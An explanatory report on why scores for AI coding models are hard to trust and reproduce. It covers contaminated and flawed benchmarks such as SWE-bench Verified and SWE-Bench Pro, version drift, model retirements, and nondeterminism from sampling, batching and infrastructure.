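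In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, giving its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

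OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Contamination helps a model more when the tests are flawed. For one problem, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description. A model that has seen the project's later code may know the name, while one that solves the problem independently will probably choose another and fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them mentioned that Django had added a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and the tests required that parameter.

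OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given little more than the problem's identifier. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI published examples but no count of the solutions each model recalled, so its evidence shows that contamination occurred but not how much it raised scores.

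OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model recalled a complete fix word for word. *SWE-Bench Pro*, in which Scale AI introduced the benchmark it had developed, gives a top score of 23.3%, for GPT-5. Within eight months, the best score had risen to 80.3%.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. One review, by AI agents and a researcher, found 200 broken tasks, and another, by software engineers, found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

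If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model, which scored 80.3%, must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of these have tests so lenient that they accept incomplete solutions. On others, a model might guess or recall a detail that the description leaves out. GPT-5.4's 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.3-Codex on this benchmark is therefore very weak evidence that it is better at coding.

No single benchmark has become the standard. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, has replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its rankings. DeepSWE has 113 problems in five languages and draws on private code to reduce the risk of contamination. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes another new benchmark, for which more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. Some developers still use SWE-Bench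 Pro, and LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* lists a score that a developer published in October 2026.

### High scores without memorisation

A model can have seen a problem and still solve it by other means. Wu and colleagues found 61 problems that the ten best systems on SWE-bench Verified all solved, even though BenchChecker had not flagged the fixes as seen. About a third of the descriptions of these problems contained hints about the solution. All ten systems failed another 30 problems even though the fixes had probably been in their training data. In 16 of these, the systems tried to change the wrong part of the code.

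Some answers that look memorised may come from the prompt. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of 251 patches that an agent using GPT-4 wrote for SWE-bench problems. In about a third of the cases, the problem description contained the complete solution. Like memorisation, this inflates scores, but testing on newer problems would not correct it if their descriptions also contained the solutions.

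Contamination can also favour fine-tuned models over general ones. Jain and colleagues compared models' scores on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench. Closed models did about equally well on both, while many fine-tuned open models did much better on HumanEval+. A small DeepSeek model, for instance, scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ but only 26.3% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Jain and colleagues suspect such models are overfitted to HumanEval, meaning they have learned to do well on its particular kind of problem. If so, HumanEval understates the lead of closed general models over fine-tuned ones.

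Whether a model's familiarity with the test code is a problem depends on how the score will be used. A team that maintains Django benefits if a model already knows the project, so a high score on old Django bugs is somewhat relevant to the team's work. A company with private code can't count on that benefit and would learn more from a test on its own recent bugs.

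## Model versions that change or disappear

Even a fair comparison on problems no model has seen scores only one version of each model. Providers keep replacing these versions, so someone who repeats the test a few months later may get answers from a different one. Some replacements have broken the programs that read a model's replies, which lowered scores even though the code was no worse. Eventually the provider shuts a version down, and outsiders can no longer repeat the test.

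### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same eight tasks to OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They set the temperature to 0.1 to keep randomness low.

For the coding task, the researchers took the 50 newest problems that LeetCode rated as easy. The earliest public solutions dated from December 2022, which made contamination less likely. They asked for "the code only" and sent each reply, unedited, to LeetCode's automatic judge. They called a reply directly executable if it ran and passed the tests.

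GPT-4's share of directly executable replies fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June snapshot had put a line of formatting marks before its code and another after it. A chat window uses these marks to display text as code, but they are not valid Python, so the code would not run. In a revised version of the paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou also removed everything around the code and scored it again:

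| Model and snapshot | Passed as received | Passed after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

GPT-4 thus solved more of the problems in June, although far fewer of its replies worked without cleaning.

With only 50 problems, some of these differences could be chance. A common check divides the difference between two shares by its standard error:

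z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of problems. If the snapshots were equally good, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. The fall from 52% to 10% gives a z of −5.1, which chance would produce less than once in a million tries. The rise from 52% to 70% gives a z of 1.9, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

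This formula treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different problems, but both snapshots answered the same 50. A paired test, which counts only the problems that exactly one snapshot solved, would be more suitable. The June snapshot solved nine more problems in total, but the percentages don't show which problems each snapshot solved. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the June snapshot solved all of the March snapshot's problems and nine others, but the rise would still be borderline if it gained 15 and lost six.

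A format change can also raise a score. Another task used a ready-made agent from LangChain, a library for building software on language models, to answer questions that require several Wikipedia passages. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. The agent could read only replies in a fixed format, and the March snapshot did not always follow that format. In one case, GPT-4 correctly found that two people were both Democrats, but the agent could not read the reply and returned an error.

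An average can also stay fairly stable while many individual answers change. On questions from a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some answers change even when researchers run the same snapshot twice. In an opinion survey, two runs of GPT-3.5's March snapshot gave different answers to 2.8% of questions, and two runs of its June snapshot differed on 7.0%. The March and June snapshots differed from each other on 27%.

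Chen, Zaharia and Zou wanted to show that large changes can occur on simple tasks, not to assess the models as a whole, so their results do not measure how much GPT-4 changed overall. They cite ChatLog, a project that tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and mostly found shifts of less than 5%.

### Behaviour and capability

Many people took the first version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). They expect behaviour to vary much more over time than capabilities, because companies regularly fine-tune existing models but do not repeat the costly pre-training.

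They argued that the coding result showed only a change in behaviour. The original paper counted the replies that ran unedited, without checking whether the code inside the formatting marks was correct.

Their other main objection concerned a mathematics task in which GPT-4 had to say whether a number was prime. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They concluded that the March snapshot nearly always guessed "prime", that the June snapshot nearly always guessed "composite", and that neither could tell primes from composites.

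Chen, Zaharia and Zou addressed both points in their revised paper. The cleaned scores showed that formatting explained the whole fall in the coding results, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. For the mathematics task, they added 500 composite numbers. On the expanded set, GPT-4's March snapshot scored 84.0% and its June snapshot scored 51.1%. The June snapshot classified about 99% of the numbers as composite, as Narayanan and Kapoor had found. But a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 50%, so the March snapshot was not simply giving that answer every time.

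In March, GPT-4 may not have been doing much more than checking the last digit. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew their composite numbers at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of these end in an even digit or a 5. Calling those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had ruled out such shortcuts by using only products of two primes above 30.

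The March snapshot's written steps do not settle the question either. For 19,997, the snapshot listed the primes up to 139 and wrote that none of them divides the number, but it showed no divisions. For 4,323, it wrote that the number is not divisible by 3, although 3 × 1,441 = 4,323.

The snapshots' responses to an instruction to reason step by step are better evidence of a change in behaviour. On the prime-number task, the March snapshot's replies averaged 638 characters and the June snapshot's about four, roughly enough for a bare "No". The researchers also asked how many "happy" numbers there were in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. With the instruction, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. Without it, accuracy was 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. The June snapshot was no worse at answering directly,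 so accuracy seems to have fallen because it no longer wrote out the steps.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the distinction between behaviour and capability may be little comfort to users. If a program depends on replies in a certain form, a change in behaviour can break it, as a loss of capability can. Researchers need the distinction to interpret scores. Sending the same prompt to two versions measures how they behave with that prompt. To find out whether one version has become less capable, researchers have to look for a prompt that suits each version. Chen, Zaharia and Zou kept their prompts fixed, so they could not tell whether a different prompt would have restored the June snapshot's step-by-step reasoning.

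### LIBRO: from bug reports to tests

Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2023) did include such an experiment in *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction*, a study of LIBRO, a tool that turns bug reports into tests. Developers often write a test that reproduces a reported bug, both to find the cause and to check the repair. As an estimate of how common this is, the paper reports that in 300 open-source Java projects, the tests developers had added with changes linked to reported issues made up a median of 28.4% of a project's test suite.

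One of their examples is a report about a Java mathematics library. The user complains that some `equals` methods return true when both inputs are NaN, a special value for undefined results, although the standard for such numbers says that NaN does not equal itself. LIBRO handles a report like this in five steps:

1. It builds a prompt from two example reports with their tests, the new report, and a request for a self-contained example that reproduces the issue. The prompt ends with `public void test`, the beginning of a Java test method, for the model to continue.
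2. It samples up to 50 answers at a temperature of 0.7. For the NaN report, the model wrote a test asserting that `equals` returns false for two NaN values.
3. It puts each test into the existing test class that contains the largest share of the test's words and symbols, and tries to add any missing imports.
4. It runs the tests on the faulty program and keeps those that compile and fail, since a test that passes has not caught the bug.
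5. It groups these tests by error message and ranks them. If even the largest group is too small, it shows the developer nothing, because the model's answers agree too little to be trusted.

Kang and colleagues counted a bug as reproduced if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the repaired one. With Codex (code-davinci-002) and 50 answers per bug, LIBRO reproduced 251 of 750 bugs in Defects4J, or 33.5%. It selected 350 bugs to show tests for, and had reproduced 219 of them. Its top-ranked test was correct for 43% of the 350. Generating and running 50 tests took about seven and a half minutes per bug on average.

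Because the Defects4J tests might have been in Codex's training data, Kang and colleagues also collected 31 bugs that developers had fixed after Codex's training cutoff. LIBRO reproduced 10 of these, or 32%. This is similar to the Defects4J rate, which suggests that memorisation was not the main reason for the Defects4J result. But with so few bugs, the underlying rate could be from about 19% to 50%, so the check could have missed a moderate effect. The rate also depends on the mix of projects, since 13 of the 31 bugs came from Checkstyle and LIBRO reproduced none of those. Checkstyle's tests depend on separate files that LIBRO couldn't access.

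Kang and colleagues then compared Codex with other models, including two snapshots of GPT-3.5. The table shows results with 10 answers per bug. The last column counts only bugs for which LIBRO showed the developer at least one test, and gives the share whose first-ranked test was correct.

| Model | Prompt | Bugs reproduced, of 750 | First-ranked test correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | Original | 173 | 60% |
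| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | First chat prompt | 164 | 49% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | First chat prompt | 72 | 31% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | Revised chat prompt | 168 | 44% |

With the first chat prompt, the newer snapshot of GPT-3.5 appeared to be less than half as good as the older one. Kang and colleagues inspected its replies and found complete test files instead of single test methods. LIBRO was designed to insert one method into an existing class and could not process a whole file correctly, so a reply could contain a good test that LIBRO never ran.

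To fix this, they moved the example tests into the system message and stressed that they wanted a method, not a file. The number of reproduced bugs rose from 72 to 168, slightly above the older snapshot's 164. The four-bug difference is too small to mean much, since 90% of the totals were between 161 and 184 when Kang and colleagues repeatedly drew 10 of Codex's 50 answers per bug.

The experiment with the revised prompt shows that most of the apparent decline came from the combination of the original prompt and the program that read the replies. Kang and colleagues conclude that their data do not show that ChatGPT had become worse. But the experiment does not prove that the two snapshots were equally capable. Kang and colleagues wrote the revised prompt after seeing how the newer snapshot failed, and they did not try it on the older one. The newer snapshot's first-ranked tests were also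 still correct slightly less often.

In LIBRO, the more of a model's answers fail in the same way, the more likely they normally are to have reproduced the bug. With the newer snapshot and the first chat prompt, this pattern did not hold. Kang and colleagues suggest that such irregularities could help detect faults that a low score alone would not explain.

They also tested 11 open models, which no provider can change or withdraw once someone has downloaded a copy. The best of these, StarCoder, reproduced 125 bugs with 10 answers per bug, while Codex reproduced 173. On the 31 recent bugs, with 50 answers each, StarCoder reproduced 9 and Codex reproduced 10.

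### The end of Codex

By the time Kang and colleagues published this comparison, OpenAI had withdrawn Codex, the model behind their first paper on LIBRO. On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut Codex down that Thursday. *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, a post in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, estimates that about a hundred papers were affected. A search of one preprint server had found 96 papers since August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract. The true number could be higher, because the search missed work published elsewhere, but some of the 96 may have mentioned Codex without using it.

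After complaints, OpenAI partly reversed the decision. The Decoder quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company "will continue to support it for researchers". Researchers had to apply through a form, and OpenAI decided who got access. It offered this access only "for a limited period of time" and did not say how long. The offer excluded companies and independent developers who had built products on Codex.

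OpenAI's spokesperson, Logan Kilpatrick, replied that Codex had always been a free, limited beta with tight usage limits, unlike the company's widely available models. Customers had been told the service was provisional, but that did not help anyone who wanted to check the published results. OpenAI suggested switching to GPT-3.5, which did not help much either. AI Snake Oil points out that if a rerun on a newer model gives a different result, nobody can tell whether the model or a flaw in the original paper is responsible.

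It is unclear when researchers lost access to code-davinci-002. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the model twice, with shutdown dates of 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024. The later date may mark the end of researchers' access, but OpenAI does not explain it. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service Azure, retired its copy on 14 June 2024.

### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their successors

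OpenAI has since ended API access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as well. In April 2026, it announced that it would shut down the snapshots gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and gpt-4-0613 and the aliases gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4 on 23 October. OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes them.

OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5 and the reasoning model o3 on 11 December 2026, the remaining GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. The table compares some of OpenAI's dates with Azure's. The Azure dates for the last five models come from a schedule Microsoft published in mid-2026 and may have changed since.

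| Snapshot or model | OpenAI's shutdown date | Azure's retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 13 September 2024 | 13 February 2025 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 13 September 2024 | 13 February 2025 |
| gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 | 6 June 2025 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 | 6 June 2025 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | 23 July 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 December 2026 | 6 February 2027 |
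| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2026 |

Azure sometimes keeps a model available a few months longer than OpenAI does, as it did with the two early GPT-3.5 snapshots. In other cases it retires a model earlier, as it did with gpt-4-0613, which it withdrew more than 16 months before OpenAI. ChatRepair's results depended on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, which neither OpenAI nor Azure has offered since February 2025. Researchers have also been unable to rerun other published studies because the models had been withdrawn.

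Some models are available for only a few months. The Azure version of gpt-5.2-codex dates from 14 January 2026, and OpenAI shut the model down about six months later. A study can easily take longer than that from its first experiment to publication.

People who want to check someone else's study can lose access to a model before it is retired. From 10 January 2024, OpenAI restricted gpt-4-0314 to customers who were already using it, so a new team could not test this snapshot even though it stayed in service for another two years.

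OpenAI can remove a model from its chat website and its API at different times. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but leave the API unchanged for the time being. A study that used the website could therefore become impossible to repeat while the same model was still available through the API.

OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, such as the Codex models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons. It gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose January shutdown it announced on 14 October. OpenAI lists these dates on the same page as the policy but does not explain the difference.

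Published shutdown dates can also conflict. OpenAI's August 2026 list records gpt-4-1106-preview as shut down on 26 March 2026 but also as due to shut down on 23 October. In *Deprecation notice*, a developer reported in the spring that the model was already gone. The developer also complained that OpenAI's email named the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the snapshot behind it, so users had to guess whether that snapshot would be shut down too.

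Fine-tuned versions of a closed model also depend on its provider. When OpenAI announced that it would retire gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, it said that models fine-tuned from that version would not be affected. In April 2026, however, it scheduled all fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 for shutdown that October. OpenAI has also closed its fine-tuning service to new customers, and existing customers cannot start training runs after 6 January 2027. Researchers therefore cannot use the service to recreate the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 that beat CodeReviewer on exact matches.

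Experiments can also depend on parts of a service other than the model. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation platform and its feature for storing reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026. Researchers who kept their only copy of a prompt there needed to save it elsewhere.

### Notice and replacement at other providers

According to a Microsoft policy page, the company sets a retirement date for an Azure model when it makes the model generally available, usually 18 months ahead. It closes the model to new customers after 12 months, sends a reminder at least 60 days before retirement, and grants no extensions. In the mid-2026 schedule, GPT-5.1 had 18 months, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had only 12.

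Microsoft says that it does not change the weights of a generally available model, and that security updates to the software running the model do not affect its output. These statements alone do not establish whether answers stay the same under a fixed version name.

When Microsoft retires a model version on Azure, it automatically moves most standard deployments (a customer's own running copies of the service) to a successor. On 31 March 2026, for example, it moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. A program that kept sending requests to the same deployment would then get answers from a newer generation of model.

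Customers can prevent this with the `NoAutoUpgrade` setting, but the deployment then stops working on the retirement date. That is safer for an experiment because an error message is hard to mistake for a result. The setting does not help with preview models, which Microsoft either forcibly upgrades or shuts down.

Anthropic promises less notice before retiring a model than it used to. Its *Model deprecations* page now promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. In 2024, according to an older version of the page, *Model Deprecations*, the company promised at least six months for most models and guaranteed at launch that a model would remain available for at least a year. The current page still gives an earliest retirement date, usually about a year after launch, but calls it tentative.

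Recent notice periods have been close to the 60-day minimum. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November. It retired Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models that Belozerov and colleagues compared with static scanners, on 5 August 2026, exactly one year after the date in the model's API name.

### Keeping the weights

A provider can stop offering a model without deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Nobody could bring back a retired model without its weights, so keeping them means old experiments could still be repeated.

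The commitment does not give researchers access to retired models. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models restricts research, but says that the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in proportion to their number. It hopes to make past models available again but has set no date. Even then, the weights alone might not reproduce an old score exactly, because an API score measures the whole service.

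Claude Opus 3 is the only exception Anthropic has described so far. The company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Anthropic intends to approve API requests liberally. The company chose this model partly because users and researchers were fond of its character, and it has not promised to do the same for other models.

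Under OpenAI's policy, some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated computing capacity through the company's sales team. OpenAI lists no price for this and does not say which models qualify, so researchers cannot count on it when planning a study.

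## Why the same request can give different results

A researcher who sends the same prompt twice to the same dated snapshot can still get two different programs. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the service normally picks each token at random. The rest comes from how companies run models on shared hardware and from what they put between the model and the customer.

### Random sampling

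Small amounts of randomness add up over a long answer. If a model has a 99% chance of choosing its preferred token at each step, it will write a 200-token function entirely from preferred tokens only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). Many of the resulting differences are harmless, such as a different variable name.

In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the behavior of programs that ChatGPT wrote from the same prompt. They sent ChatGPT the prompt for each of 829 problems five times, ran the five programs on the problem's tests and recorded every output. The problems came from HumanEval and two mostly harder collections, CodeContests and APPS. The main experiments used a single snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, so an announced version change cannot explain the differences.

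The table shows the share of problems for which no test produced the same output from all five programs.

| Benchmark | Problems | Temperature 1 (default) | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | 75.8% | 43.6% |
| APPS | 500 | 51.0% | 27.4% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 47.6% | 18.3% |

Across all 829 problems, this works out at 55% for the default temperature and 29% for temperature 0.

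This measure is strict because one program that crashes on every test is enough to prevent agreement among the five. Ouyang and colleagues overstate the difference when they describe the programs in such cases as completely different in meaning. On HumanEval at the default temperature, pairs of the five programs agreed on 67% of test outputs on average. But for 39.6% of the HumanEval problems, at least one program passed every test and another passed none. A single request for one of these problems could therefore have produced either a complete success or a complete failure.

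The average quality of the programs changed much less. On CodeContests, they passed 16% of tests at temperature 1 and 15% at temperature 0, so the lower temperature gave more consistent answers with almost no loss of quality. Of 76 papers on code generation that Ouyang and colleagues examined, only 21% took nondeterminism into account.

### Rounding and batches

At temperature 0, an answer can change only if the tokens' scores change. Each score is a sum of many numbers, and computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, the total would be 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one ranks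 first.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, rejects the common explanation that the order of the additions varies mainly because graphics processors finish simultaneous calculations in an unpredictable order. Its author, Horace He, repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time.

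He blames batching, in which a server saves time by processing several customers' requests together. In a large batch, each processor core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software divides each sum among several cores and adds the partial results at the end. The order of the additions therefore depends on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service, and a researcher cannot see or control that.

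To show the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model, at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 answers went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

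Thinking Machines then replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers came out identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a speed test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version still took 62% longer than the standard software, though the company had not put much effort into making it fast. A provider that adopted such a fix would need more hardware to serve the same customers, unless it could reduce the slowdown.

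Closed providers do not publish enough about their servers for outsiders to confirm that batches cause the variation in their models' answers, but one result from Ouyang and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. At temperature 0, they asked for five CodeContests programs in a single request, and the programs agreed on practically every test. Five programs from separate requests all agreed on only 37% of tests. Most of the variation therefore arose between requests, as one would expect if the batch changed from one request to the next, though the service may have copied one answer five times within the single request.

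*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors, like changing the batch size, can alter a model's answers at temperature 0. The effect was especially strong in models that reason before answering, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to different reasoning and sometimes a different result. Someone who downloads an open model can at least keep the hardware and batch size fixed.

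### Seeds and fingerprints

A seed makes the random draws repeatable, but the service compares those draws with the model's probabilities, which can change between requests. Suppose the model gives `for` a probability of 0.6000. The service draws a number between 0 and 1 and continues the program with `for` if the number is below that probability, and with `while` otherwise. Two requests with the same seed both draw 0.6001, so the first gets `while`. If rounding in a different batch raises the probability of `for` to 0.6002, the second gets `for`, and the programs may have little in common after that. At temperature 0 there are no random draws, so a seed makes no difference.

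OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`, now deprecated like the `seed` field, helped users interpret differences between replies to the same request. If two replies had different fingerprints, OpenAI had changed its server configuration, which could explain a different answer. Answers could still differ when the fingerprints matched, because the same servers can process a request in batches of different sizes.

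### Hidden instructions and settings

A product built on a model adds instructions and settings of its own, and its owner can change these while the model stays the same. Anthropic's Claude Code changed in three such ways in March and April 2026. Users complained that the models had become worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains what had happened:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce long waits. It told users about the change, but most of them kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.
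- On 26 March, it released an update that should have deleted the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion happen on every later turn. The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a hidden instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the instruction four days later, after a test showed a 3% drop in performance for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

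Anthropic says none of this affected the API, so a researcher who called Claude Opus 4.6 directly would have avoided all three problems. A researcher who tested the same model through Claude Code could have got different results in February and April. Setting the reasoning effort explicitly would have prevented the first problem but not the other two.

Anthropic's tests did not catch the changes at first. According to InfoQ (2026), employees were using different versions of Claude Code from the public, and the tests of the new instruction were too narrow to detect a 3% drop. Some of the best outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code session files and found that the agent had begun to edit code sooner instead of researching it first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but that the symptoms in the two accounts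 closely match.

A service can also send requests to different models or groups of servers. If every reply carries the same product name, a customer cannot tell from the name which model or server produced it.

### Faults on the servers

In August and September 2025, three faults, including one in routing, made several Claude models worse, this time for API requests too. In the largest, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer prompts. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests when it began on 5 August. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after Anthropic changed how it distributed requests among its servers.

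The routing was also "sticky", so if one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Some users therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The errors would not necessarily have been spread evenly across a researcher's experiment. A researcher who sent 500 requests in the worst hour might have expected about 80 to go to the wrong server, but could have had far more or none at all.

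The other two faults affected the choice of tokens. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The other came from a bug in the compiler for Google's AI chips and could make the service drop the most probable token.

The faults overlapped and affected different models for different periods. According to Anthropic's notices, quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had problems for 56.5 hours, Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and some requests for Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September. A few days later, Anthropic added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models in *Model output quality* (2025). All these models kept their names throughout. Researchers who had recorded the dates of their requests could check them against the notices, but only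 after Anthropic had found and published the faults.

Many users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately reduced quality to save money. The company denied this, saying it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outside commentators pointed instead to the difficulty of running the same models on three hardware platforms.

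### Agents and their equipment

When a model works in several steps, each step depends on the ones before it, so an early difference can change everything that follows. *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?* (2023) suggests setting the temperature to 0 to make ChatGPT's code more consistent when it answers in a single round, but when ChatGPT corrected its code over several rounds, the results could differ even at temperature 0.

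Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between repeated runs. They tested three open models, each with two agent programs and at two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

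In one case, a Qwen model running at temperature 0 had to add a method to a Django class. Two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

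Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs, and it could lower scores. A model fine-tuned for agentic coding solved an average of 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. Another model scored about the same at both settings. The advice to use a low temperature for code therefore doesn't hold for every model, though ChatGPT's results on CodeContests made it seem reasonable.

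A single average can also hide how unreliable an agent is. With a different agent program, the same fine-tuned model solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. A developer who can test several candidate fixes may care most about the 52.9%, while one who lets the agent work unattended may care more about the 15.5%.

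An agent's score also depends on the computer that runs its code. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares the same Claude model's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different settings for memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

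Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed because of the equipment fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly, since the agent would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Beyond that point, equipment failures fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models began by installing several large Python libraries, and under a tight limit the computer ran out of memory before they had written any of the solution.

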